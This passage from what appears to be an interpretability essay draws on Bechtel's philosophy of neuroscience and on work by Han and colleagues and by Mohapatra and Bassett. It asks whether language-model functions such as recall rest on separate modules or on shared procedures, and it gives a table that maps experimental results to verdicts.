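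According to Bechtel, when two tasks activate the same brain area, researchers have a reason to look for an operation the tasks share, but the overlap does not identify that operation. In 1994 Tulving and colleagues linked part of the left prefrontal cortex to retrieving facts and storing memories of events. This part was very close to an area that earlier studies had found active when people think of a verb to go with a noun. Tulving's team argued that the verb task also involves storing a memory of an event. Gabrieli and colleagues later suggested in a review that the region may instead perform the same operation in language and in several kinds of memory, and the overlap alone could not show which explanation was right.

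Bechtel also thinks that psychologists have looked for operations that are too large or too small, and he compares them with early researchers on fermentation. Physiologists explained fermentation as a series of smaller fermentations, which left the process itself unexplained. Chemists described adding and removing single atoms, but they could not tell which of these changes were possible. The breakthrough was the discovery that organic compounds contain standard groups of atoms, which reactions add, remove or move. In a language model, "recalling" is probably too large an operation to explain much, and the activity of one neuron is too small. Copying a word from earlier in the text, as the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium do, is closer to the right size.

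### From results to a verdict

The next table combines these criteria with the tests of overlap, damage and change of task. It applies when the researchers have kept the subject matter and answer format the same, matched the tasks for difficulty and decided in advance how large a loss of performance counts as damage.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The functions overlap far less than repeated searches for one function do. Each can fail without the others, and inserting the right cue does not restore it | Separate modules |
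| The functions overlap about as much as repeated searches for one function do. Damage to the common components impairs them all. Changing the cue changes what these components do, and inserting the right cue restores any function that fails alone | Shared procedures |
| Damage to the common components impairs every function, but damage to certain others impairs only one, and no cue restores it | Shared core with specialised parts |
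| The functions share components, but these do the same work in every function | Undecided: look for what makes the answers differ |
| The result changes with the unit, the threshold or the search method | Undecided overall: give a separate result for each choice |
| A modular and a procedural explanation predict new interventions equally well | Undecided: find an intervention on which they disagree |

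The line between a shared core with specialised parts and separate modules is not sharp, because two functions can share many components that contribute little to either. Researchers should therefore report how much the shared components contribute to each function as well as how many there are.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Han and colleagues concluded that language models develop a modular architecture, while Mohapatra and Bassett concluded that the same components take on different roles when the task changes. These conclusions are compatible because the two teams studied different components and different tasks.

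| | Han and colleagues | Mohapatra and Bassett |
|---|---|---|
| Components | MLP neurons | Mainly attention heads |
| Tasks | Distant, such as grammar and physics | Close, such as reading Fact 1 and reading Fact 2 |
| Main finding | Distant tasks have mostly different top neurons | The same heads respond to whichever fact the task requires |

A model with general-purpose heads for copying and specialised neurons for physics could produce both results.

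By the criteria in the verdict table, the results from Han and colleagues look most like a shared core with parts specialised by subject matter. Those from Mohapatra and Bassett look like a shared procedure for reading one fact or another. Neither team compared recalling, inventing and estimating, so the verdict for those functions is still undecided.

The two methods would conflict only if they gave opposite answers about the same components and tasks. Researchers could test this by damaging groups of heads in one of Mohapatra and Bassett's models while it reads Fact 1 or Fact 2. If damaging one group impaired only Fact 1, damaging another impaired only Fact 2, and adding the task vector fixed neither impairment, it would be hard to argue that the heads are shared. Researchers could also look for a task vector that makes the neurons for physical reasoning do social reasoning. If they found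 one, those neurons would not be a module for physics.
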